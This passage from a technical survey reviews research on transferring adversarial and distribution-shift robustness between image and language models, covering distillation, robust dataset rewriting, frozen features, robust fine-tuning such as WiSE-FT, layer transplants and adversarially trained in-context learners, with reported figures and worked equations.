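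SubDistill, the most robust method in the comparison, also trains the student to match the part of the teacher's internal representation that matters most for the bird task, at each of four layers. Matching layers isn't enough by itself, since three other methods that do so did little better than matching outputs alone for the two larger teachers. When only half the images contained digits, SubDistill students stayed above 91%, while students trained only on outputs scored between 63% and 84%.

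Chormai and colleagues tuned every method on images with randomised digits. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do that, so the losses in practice may be larger. The digits are also an artificial shortcut that is unusually easy to learn.

Zhou and colleagues' altered images address the same weakness in a different way. They provide more inputs on which CLIP can respond differently from an ordinary ImageNet model, so the student has more of CLIP's distinctive behavior to copy.

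### Generated images in place of the original data

Data-free distillation removes the original images altogether. A developer might hold a robust face-recognition model, for instance, but have no right to use the faces it was trained on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, introduced a version for adversarial robustness. A generator turns random noise into images $\hat x$, and the student then trains on attacked versions of them with the teacher's soft labels. The generator minimises

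$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,t(\hat x)\big)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(\hat x),s(\hat x)\big).$$

The first term favours images that the teacher confidently assigns to a chosen class $y$, which tends to make them resemble the original data. The second favours images on which student and teacher disagree.

Confident labels contain little information beyond the class, so optimizing for resemblance alone makes the soft labels less useful. The method therefore sets $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the product of the number of classes and the teacher's average confidence. With ten classes and an average confidence of 0.9, $\lambda$ is 0.11, so the generator mostly optimizes for disagreement. Wang's team argues that a student can still learn less from generated images than from the originals, because both the images and the teacher's labels carry less information.

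DERD, a later method described in *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), uses an ordinary teacher for clean accuracy and a robust teacher for robustness. Both label the same generated images, and DERD combines their conflicting gradients into one update. *FERD* also examines a further drawback of data-free training in five other methods. The students were robust on roughly the same classes as their teacher, but the gaps in robustness between classes became much wider, even though the generators produced every class equally often. FERD's own method generates more images of the weak classes and spreads the attacks over more target classes. For a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy on the weakest class by 6.4% under AutoAttack.

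The name "data-free" is also slightly misleading, because several of these generators, including FERD's, still use a statistical summary of the original images. They match the averages and variances of the teacher's internal signals, which were stored during its training. Other methods substitute public images for the private ones, and according to Wang's team, these methods degrade drastically as the public images become less similar to the private ones.

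### Copying where a model looks

A student can instead copy its teacher's attention maps, and Ponnock tested whether copying them also transfers the teacher's robustness. The teacher was a small vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images from 100 ImageNet classes. Some students started from random weights and learned to classify while matching the teacher's attention maps. Others started from the teacher's weights and were fine-tuned in the usual way.

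The copying students reproduced the teacher's attention almost perfectly. On new images, their average KL divergence from it was 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students. Yet the copying students were less robust when training stopped. Ponnock measured robustness as the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution accuracy, averaged over four natural shifts, and set one percentage point in advance as the smallest gap that would matter.

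| Copying student stopped at epoch | Gap to fine-tuning when stopped | Gap after all 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 220 | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 290 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

The stopping rule ended training when ID accuracy seemed to level off, but robustness was still improving. After the full schedule, the gap was below the threshold for two of the three random seeds and just above it for the third. ID accuracies were then within about 1.5 points of each other, so using a ratio instead of a fitted baseline matters less here than in the comparison over training time.

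In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, the attention pattern settled by epoch 24, but robustness peaked around epoch 294. The student probably learned the features behind its robustness on its own, with the copied attention as a useful starting point. Students trained from scratch, without copied attention, ended about 7 points lower on the robustness measure, though they were also less accurate in distribution.

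The fully trained copying students did not catch up on synthetic corruptions. On ImageNet-C, they kept about 71% of their ID accuracy, compared with 75% for a fine-tuned network and 72% for one trained from scratch. The last two figures each come from a single network, and the study used one small architecture, one teacher and 100 classes.

Attention maps don't always help even with ID accuracy. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tried 20 teachers from 11 model families. Students of seven families beat a network trained from scratch, but students of the other four, CLIP among them, did worse. The team tested two successful and two failing families out of distribution:

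| Teacher | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +8.4 | +6.4 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
| DINO | +8.0 | +6.9 | +7.3 | +6.0 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −3.4 | −3.7 | −3.1 | −2.4 |

(Changes are in percentage points relative to training from scratch.)

The failing teachers have components that the standard student lacks, such as learned factors that rescale each layer's contribution. When Qin and colleagues added the teacher's components to the student, with random initial values, teachers from all four families began to help the student. The same components lowered accuracy in students trained without a teacher, so they must have helped by making the copied attention usable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, CLIP's outputs improved students of several architectures without any such matching.

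### Language models that learn from their own answers

In language models, the student can produce its own transfer set. Ordinary distillation trains it on text the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation lets the student answer a prompt $x$ and has the teacher assess every token, or word piece, of the answer $y$. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is

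$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(s(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i}),\,t(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big),$$

averaged over prompts and the student's answers. In practice, developers often estimate it from the tokens the student actually wrote. If the student gave a token probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the token gets a score of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the score is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely.

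*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) varied one kind of shift at a time, mostly with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. Students did equally well whether they trained on 25,000 maths problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts or on 25,000 that it never solved. Even grade-school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain. The students seem to have learned how the teacher reasons, which did not require correct answers.

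Training on short English problems also improved students on Chinese problems and on long problems made by chaining several together. The size of the improvement depended on the teacher's origin. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the model the student started from, the student came close to the teacher's level on both kinds of problem. Training on maths prompts alone also brought its programming score close to the teacher's, and training on code or science prompts improved its maths.

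Teachers from a different base model helped mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. A 14-billion-parameter teacher from another base was better at maths than the same-origin teacher, but it produced a much weaker 7-billion-parameter student, which gained almost nothing on long problems. During training, the most probable next tokens of student and teacher increasingly overlapped for same-origin pairs, but not for the others. Li and colleagues conclude that a shared origin lets the student move towards the teacher's behaviour as a whole. In the main comparisons, however, the teachers from another base were also much larger than their students, which could explain part of the difference. Shared origin also matters when models pass on traits through unrelated text.

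When transfer is broad, the student also picks up the teacher's weaknesses. One maths teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the prompts were about maths or science. Developers often combine specialist teachers by sending each prompt to the expert in its subject, but this doesn't confine a teacher's influence to that subject. In one run, a same-origin teacher handled science and instruction-following while a teacher from another base model handled maths. Giving the maths teacher more of the prompts made the student worse at maths, because the student was getting most of its mathematical ability from the same-origin teacher.

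It is less clear how much of this depends on the student writing its own training text. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) trained small models to rank search results. On-policy and ordinary distillation scored almost the same in distribution (0.762 and 0.761 on a standard ranking score), but the on-policy student was more robust under shift. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also found that on-policy training can help on harder tasks, but the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence explained substantially more of the variation. Its students had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

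Some shifts remain difficult. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, distillation changed the student's scores by only 2 to 5 points on two unfamiliar chart-reading tests, where the teacher scored 41%. Facts may also transfer less readily than methods. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separately varied a teacher's extra facts and extra skills in synthetic tasks, and reported that the student learned the new skills but not the new facts. The teacher has little chance to reinforce an unfamiliar fact if the student never writes it down.

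## Reusing a robust model's features and weights

Distillation copies a model's answers, but a developer who has the robust model itself can also reuse its features or weights. An influential early experiment reused a robust network's features indirectly, by using them to rewrite a dataset.

### A dataset rewritten by a robust network

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

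$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.8, and an attacker can lower it by 0.3, to 0.5. This feature is robust. Another has an average agreement of 0.9, but an attacker can lower it by 2, to −1.1, so under attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't favor the first feature, and the second is slightly more useful on clean images.

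Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because image datasets contain many fragile features. To show that these features are real signals, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of those classes.

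If fragile features cause the problem, removing them from the data should let ordinary training produce a robust network. The team tried this in four steps:

1. Adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10, and call the output of its second-to-last layer $g(x)$.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change that second image by gradient descent until its features match $g(x)$ as closely as possible.
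4. Store the result with the label of $x$.

The robust network represents the new image and $x$ almost identically. Features that the robust network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen image, so they carry no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rewritten images without any attacks and tested it on the original test images. The limits are on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

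| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rewritten with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rewritten with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The third row shows that a network can gain robustness from its training images alone. The new network was trained without attacks or soft labels, and networks of other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not just encode the first network's weights. But the same procedure with an ordinary network as the guide produced no robustness, as the last row shows. The original 50,000 photographs already contained the robust features, yet ordinary training on them gave a network with no robustness at the larger limit.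 The images helped only after an adversarially trained network had been used to select which features to keep. I would therefore count this as a form of distillation, with images in place of soft labels, and not as evidence that a better collection of photographs would do the same.

Much of the robustness also failed to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues measured part of this loss at the smaller limit. The new network had 77% robust accuracy on the rewritten training images, 62% on rewritten test images and 48% on real test images. About half of this decline comes from overfitting and half from the difference between rewritten and real images.

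Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with limits on each pixel, and the loss was larger still. At 3/255, the network trained on rewritten images kept 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, it kept 2.0% against 61.6%. (Each attack aimed at one particular wrong class, which is generally weaker than letting it reach any wrong class, so all of these figures are probably generous.)

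They considered two explanations. The network might have learned only robust features but still have blind spots peculiar to its weights, or fragile features might have come back. To tell these apart, they trained four more copies from different random starting points and checked whether attacks on the first network also changed the copies' predictions. An attack that exploits a blind spot peculiar to one network should leave the copies mostly unaffected. At a perturbation size of 8/255, under 10% of the successful attacks left them mostly unaffected. Most of the attacks exploited features that all the networks had learned, so the fragile features had returned. They also repeated the rewriting procedure with the new network as the guide, and the resulting images resembled those that an ordinary network produces.

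Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network will use. Robust features seem to be built partly from fragile ones, so an image that contains robust features also contains fragile ones, and ordinary training can rely on either. The students in Chormai and colleagues' wading-bird experiment had the same problem when they learned the pasted digits instead of the birds.

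### Freezing the feature extractor

The more direct approach is to keep the robust network and replace only its last layer, which turns features into class scores. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, first tested whether this preserves robustness on the original task. They took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the final blocks to random values and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy did not fall when they retrained only about the last block, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

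They then froze everything except the last layer, which they trained on clean images from a new task, with no adversarial training on that task. The attack in every row is 20-step PGD, with a limit of 5/255 for the ImageNet features and 8/255 for the others. The final column gives the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained on the new task.

| Source of the frozen features | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Direct adversarial training |
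|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The same half | 65.0% | 25.16% | – |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other half | 58.5% | 15.86% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

With features from an ordinary network, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%, so the robustness comes from the frozen layers. It also extends to classes that the adversarial training never included, which no CIFAR-10 distillation experiment could show. But robust accuracy fell by more than a third on 50 unfamiliar classes, even though their images came from the same dataset and had the same size and style.

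Shafahi and colleagues point out that the ImageNet network had only about 27% robust accuracy, so the 22.66% on CIFAR-10 retains most of it. I think this comparison makes the transfer look more successful than it was, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, since no attack can change its answer. The transferred classifier scored about 13 points above that baseline, while direct adversarial training scored 43 points above it.

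The team makes a similar comparison for the two halves of CIFAR-100. The two classifiers average 20.5% robust accuracy, close to the 22.8% of a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes, but each chooses among only 50 classes, which is easier.

Why does freezing preserve some robustness but not all of it? A simple bound shows what the new layer can and can't inherit. Let $z(x)$ be the frozen features and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. If the classifier puts $x$ in class $c$, its lead over class $k$ can change under a perturbation $\delta$ by at most

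$$\|w_c-w_k\|\cdot\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|.$$

The prediction is safe as long as this is smaller than the lead over every other class. Suppose the lead is 2 and an attack can move the features by 0.3. If the two classes' weights are a distance of 4 apart, the lead changes by at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the prediction holds. If they are 10 apart, the lead can change by 3, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed, even though the features are just as stable. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2023) proved bounds of this general kind in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. In their analysis, the stability of the pretrained features limits how much robustness a linear classifier on top can lose, whatever method produced the features. The guarantee still depends on the new classifier's margins, which will be small if the task's classes lie close together in the frozen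 features.

The choice of weights matters even when the task stays the same. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, noted that Shafahi and colleagues had tested last-layer retraining on very few networks, and repeated the test with more architectures and attack limits. They kept the features and the dataset the same and retrained only the last layer on clean images.

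| Network and Euclidean attack limit | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.5 | 88.3% → 88.8% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 3 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 22.9% → 8.7% |
| ImageNet, limit 0.5 | 73.2% → 73.2% | 63.4% → 62.3% |
| ImageNet, limit 5 | 56.1% → 58.7% | 27.8% → 22.1% |

(The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet one a ResNet-50.)

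Retraining the last layer on clean images removes almost no robustness when the perturbation limit is small, which fits what Shafahi and colleagues saw, but it can destroy more than half of the robustness when the limit is large. An adversarially trained network evidently still computes some fragile features, which its original last layer had learned to ignore. Training a new last layer only on clean images doesn't penalize it for using them.

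Frozen features are most useful when the new task has few images, since adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues found that frozen ImageNet features beat both adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the ImageNet network, on clean and attacked images. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust but took about three times as much computation.

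Their paper also shows that PGD can overstate robustness. A classifier with five hidden layers on top of ordinary ImageNet features appeared to have 6.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but an attack with a loss that does not saturate reduced this to zero. The extra layers had only made the classifier so confident that PGD's gradients became too small to be useful. When the classifier used robust ImageNet features instead, it stayed robust under the second attack.

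### Accuracy on new tasks is a different question

The main experiments in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measure whether a network that starts from robust ImageNet weights is more *accurate* on a new task, with no attack at test time. People often cite the paper as evidence that robustness transfers, which these experiments don't measure.

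Robust networks often transfer better than ordinary ones. With frozen features, they matched or beat ordinary networks on all 12 classification tasks. They scored 81.2% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100 and 44.2% against 38.5% on aircraft models, with almost no difference on flowers and pets. When the whole network was fine-tuned, robust networks were still ahead on CIFAR-100, at 89.2% against 86.2%, and level or slightly ahead on most other tasks. They did this even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself, and ImageNet accuracy had been the best known predictor of transfer.

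The best training limit was a perturbation length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best limit depends on how fine the relevant details are. If two classes differ only in one pixel, by less than the training limit, a robust network is trained to ignore that difference. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size turns each pixel into a block, which makes the differences between classes coarser. The experiment also slightly favors robust networks because the team could choose the best of several training limits for each task, though they reran the chosen setting with new random seeds.

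Good starting weights help a network learn a new task even if it loses its robustness while learning. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with almost no constraint. The network reached 89.1% clean accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the frozen version, but its robust accuracy was only 0.6%.

### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

Freezing keeps the robustness at a cost in accuracy, and unrestricted fine-tuning does the reverse. Shafahi and colleagues looked for a compromise by adding a penalty to the training loss,

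$$\lambda\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2,$$

where $z_0(x)$ are the robust network's original features and $z(x)$ the current ones. This is again distillation, with the network's earlier self as teacher. At $\lambda=0.001$ the penalty was too weak, and robust accuracy was 4.7%. At $\lambda=0.005$ the network had 79.4% clean accuracy and 17.6% robust accuracy, which makes it as robust as the frozen version and seven points more accurate.

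Robustness to natural shifts erodes in much the same way during fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that models pretrained on large datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. Models pretrained on larger and more diverse data had more of it before it vanished. This fits the toy model behind the straight line, in which a classifier rises above the line only if its weights contain information about the shift. Fine-tuning on one dataset supplies no such information and can overwrite what the pretrained weights contained.

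Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning usually adds an untrained last layer to a pretrained network and then updates all the layers together. The last layer's early predictions are mostly wrong, and correcting these errors changes the features a lot, but only for inputs like the training data. The features for other inputs stay as they were, so the last layer, which was trained on the changed features, fits them poorly.

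This can happen even in a network with two inputs. Let the pretrained feature be $z=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, let the last layer multiply it by $v$, and let the correct answer be $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained feature already equals the correct answer, so $v=1$ solves the task. Suppose $x_2$ is always zero in the training data and fine-tuning starts from $v=0$. Gradient descent with small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together and keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its starting value of 1. It stops when $vb_1=1$, at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The network is then exactly right on the training distribution. But $b_2$ is still 1, because its gradient is zero whenever $x_2$ is zero, so for an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ the network outputs about 0.79 instead of 1.

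Training only the last layer (linear probing) would have found $v=1$ and left the feature unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network would then change nothing, since the error is already zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Across ten datasets with natural shifts, ordinary fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than linear probing in distribution and 7 points less accurate OOD. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in distribution and 10 points OOD.

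An untrained last layer can't be the only cause, however. CLIP starts with a good last layer, which it gets from the text prompts, and fine-tuned CLIP models still lose accuracy under shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* by going partway back. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages the weights from before and after:

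$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+a\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

The averaged model is the original at $a=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $a=1$. Averages in between were often better than either model. With ImageNet as the fine-tuning data, WiSE-FT raised accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. It needs no extra training or extra computation when the model is used.

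Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally work. For example, in a network that computes $uvx$, the weights $u=v=1$ and $u=v=-1$ give exactly the same function, but their average is $u=v=0$, which always outputs zero. WiSE-FT works because the fine-tuned weights started from the original ones and stayed close to them. The method can therefore transfer robustness from a model to its own fine-tuned version, but it would not help a developer who wants to move robustness into a network with unrelated weights or a different architecture.

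### Constraining the function

Other methods hold the model near its starting point during fine-tuning. They penalise changes in the weights, in the features or in the outputs on the training images. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, found that none of these worked reliably across different versions of CLIP. They argue that the aim should be to preserve the function itself, including its values on inputs that the fine-tuning data do not contain. Real OOD images are not available during training, so they substitute randomly augmented copies $\tilde x$ of the training images. With $f_0$ for the original model and $f$ for the fine-tuned one, the loss is

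$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda_1\,|f(\tilde x)-f_0(\tilde x)|^2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The second term keeps the model close to the original on altered images. The third trains it to give the same answer on an image and its altered copy, much as AugMix does. The table shows results after fine-tuning on ImageNet. "OOD" is the average over shifted test sets.

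| Method | ViT-B/16, ID | ViT-B/16, OOD | ResNet-50, ID | ResNet-50, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 41.6% |
| Penalty on weights (L2-SP) | 75.5% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| Penalty on features (LDIFS) | 81.4% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 41.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 83.3% | 63.0% | 76.9% | 46.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but lowered its accuracy under shift by 5. The function-space method gained 15 points on ImageNet and also improved accuracy under shift, and it was the only method compared that improved the convolutional network's OOD accuracy. For ViT-B/32, a transformer of about the same size that cuts images into larger patches, the third term alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, still below the 49.8% it had before fine-tuning.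 Using both terms raised it to 52.2%, so most of the benefit comes from staying close to the original model.

These gains in accuracy do not imply gains in effective robustness. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 83.3%, but its OOD accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.0%. If the two had risen along a line of slope one on the probit scale, OOD accuracy would have reached about 77%. That figure is only a rough guide because the slopes for real test sets differ, but even the best method here seems to have lost a good part of CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet alone.

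Preserving the original model also makes sense only if it has learned something useful for the task. On photographs from wildlife camera traps, the CLIP transformer started at 15.2% accuracy for unseen camera locations. Ordinary fine-tuning on other locations raised this to 64.1%, and Yuan and colleagues' method raised it to 78.3%. CLIP had learned so little about this task beforehand that training on new data improved its accuracy under distribution shift too.

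### Which layers hold the robustness

If a model's robustness came from only some of its layers, a developer could transplant just those. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for such layers in CLIP. They compared the ordinary model with a version adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet with a method called FARE. They replaced the ordinary model's parts with the robust model's, one after another from the input upwards, and attacked each hybrid with perturbations of up to 4/255.

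On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP had 0% robust accuracy. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and further replacements added little.

The two parts appear to work differently. The robust embedding layer suppresses fine detail and preserves coarse shapes, which weakens a perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network. The robust attention module's output hardly changes with the image. When Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images, the average cosine similarity was 0.95, against 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

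The robust model's deeper layers lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data. When the team repeated the replacements on a dataset of flowers, which the adversarial fine-tuning had not included, both clean and robust accuracy gradually declined as more layers came from the robust model. They attribute this to overfitting. In their view, the deep layers had adapted to ImageNet's classes, while the early layers' filtering works for any kind of image.

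They used this idea to build R-Adapt, a defence that leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the input slightly and replaces most or all of the first attention module's output with a fixed pattern. The strongest version trains this pattern on 2,000 adversarial images. Its clean accuracy averaged 67.0% over 16 datasets, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP and 56.2% for the FARE model, which was trained on 1.28 million images.

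The claim about R-Adapt's robustness needs more caution. Nie and colleagues report 57.2% accuracy for R-Adapt and 52.8% for FARE under AutoAttack's version of PGD, but 53.5% and 53.7% under plain PGD with the same limit. Robustness should be judged by the lowest accuracy under any attack, and by that standard the two are about equal. A version of R-Adapt with no training drops from 48.4% under AutoAttack's version to 39.2% under plain PGD. The simpler attack is rarely so much more effective, which suggests that a stronger attack designed for this defence might lower the figures further. These doubts don't affect the gain in clean accuracy.

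These results do not obviously fit with those of Shafahi and colleagues, whose networks lost their robustness when clean retraining extended beyond the last few blocks, even with the early layers still in place. The experiments differ in architecture, dataset, attack limit and treatment of the later layers. Nie and colleagues left CLIP's later layers unchanged, whereas Shafahi and colleagues retrained theirs, so those layers could have learned to use any fragile signals that the early ones let through. That would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

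Early layers matter for corruptions as well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, tracked how much noise, blur and other image corruptions change a network's features. Features in the shallow layers were most stable early in ordinary training and became steadily less stable, a decline that did not occur in the deep layers.

One way to keep the early state is to freeze the shallow layers partway through training. Another is to let training continue, then reset those layers to an earlier copy and resume training with a much lower learning rate for them. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. Both methods use the same training images as the baseline, so robustness here depends on when the weights stopped changing as well as on the data. A smaller network, MobileNetV2,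 improved only slightly and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 gains are also modest compared with the roughly nine points that AugMix gained on the same kind of test.

The lesson for developers is to choose which layers to update based on what each one contributes. They face the same choice when fine-tuning language models for alignment.

### A proof for robust in-context learning

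All of these methods change some weights for the new task, whereas in-context learning changes none. A transformer reads a few labelled examples as part of its input and uses them to classify a new one. If such a model could be robust on tasks it wasn't trained on, a company could adversarially train it once, and its customers would need only clean examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this is possible for a simple family of tasks.

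Each task has two classes, $y=\pm1$, and its inputs have the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same for every task, but each task has a new matrix $U$, a random rotation or reflection. The same two Gaussian clouds therefore have a different orientation in each task, and the transformer has to infer it from the examples. The examples are clean, and the attacker may change only the new input, moving it by a Euclidean distance of up to $b$, where $b$ must be smaller than the length of $\mu$.

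The best possible robust classifier for such a task is linear. When $\Sigma$ is diagonal with variances $\lambda_i$, its weight on coordinate $i$ of $a$ is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with $b$. Suppose there are two coordinates. The first has mean 2 and variance 4, so it is strong but noisy. The second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04, so it is weak but varies little. Without an attacker the weights are 0.5 and 5, and on average the two coordinates contribute equally to the classifier's decision. An attacker with a budget of about 0.44 could push the second coordinate well past zero. This budget corresponds to $\tau=1$, which gives weights of 0.40 and 0.19, so the robust classifier relies mainly on the strong coordinate. The first coordinate is a robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and the second is a fragile one.

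Kumano shows that a linear transformer, a simplified kind whose attention leaves out the usual softmax function, can learn this rule. Each layer lets it build a more complicated combination of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It has enough layers if their number is at least $r$, which for diagonal $\Sigma$ is the number of different variances among the coordinates with a non-zero mean. After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks, and with $N$ clean examples of a new task, its robust error exceeds the best possible by an amount of order at most

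$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

One term covers what the model learns from pretraining, and the other covers what it learns from the examples. The bound shrinks to zero only if both numbers grow.

Ordinary pretraining does not achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The model learns the rule with $\tau=0$, so if $r$ is at least 2, the robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount. Ordinary pretraining is enough when all the variances are equal, because $\tau$ then rescales every weight by the same factor and the two rules agree.

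Robustness has drawbacks in this setting too. Adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with infinite data. In one version of the problem, with $d$-dimensional inputs, one example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error on clean inputs, but doing so under attack requires on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth with dimension for training data.

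Kumano also tried six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on real images. Each task was to tell two classes apart, and the test classes did not appear in pretraining.

| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

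On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 38.6 points on unfamiliar classes. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy was barely above the 50% that a model would score by always giving the same answer.

The theorem covers new tasks that differ from the pretraining tasks only in orientation, with the same mean, covariance and attack budget. The pretrained weights can therefore store the correct balance between strong and fragile coordinates. A task with different variances would need a different balance, and Kumano leaves open whether the model could find it from clean examples. Kumano also leaves open whether the result holds for non-Gaussian inputs or for models of the size that companies now pretrain.

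## How far alignment training generalises beyond its data

Developers align a language model partly by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as refusing to help with a burglary or politely correcting a user's mistake. These examples can't cover every situation in which people will use the model. Alignment generalisation is how far the trained behaviour extends to situations the examples don't cover. Researchers measure it much as they measure a classifier's robustness, by comparing results in and out of distribution.

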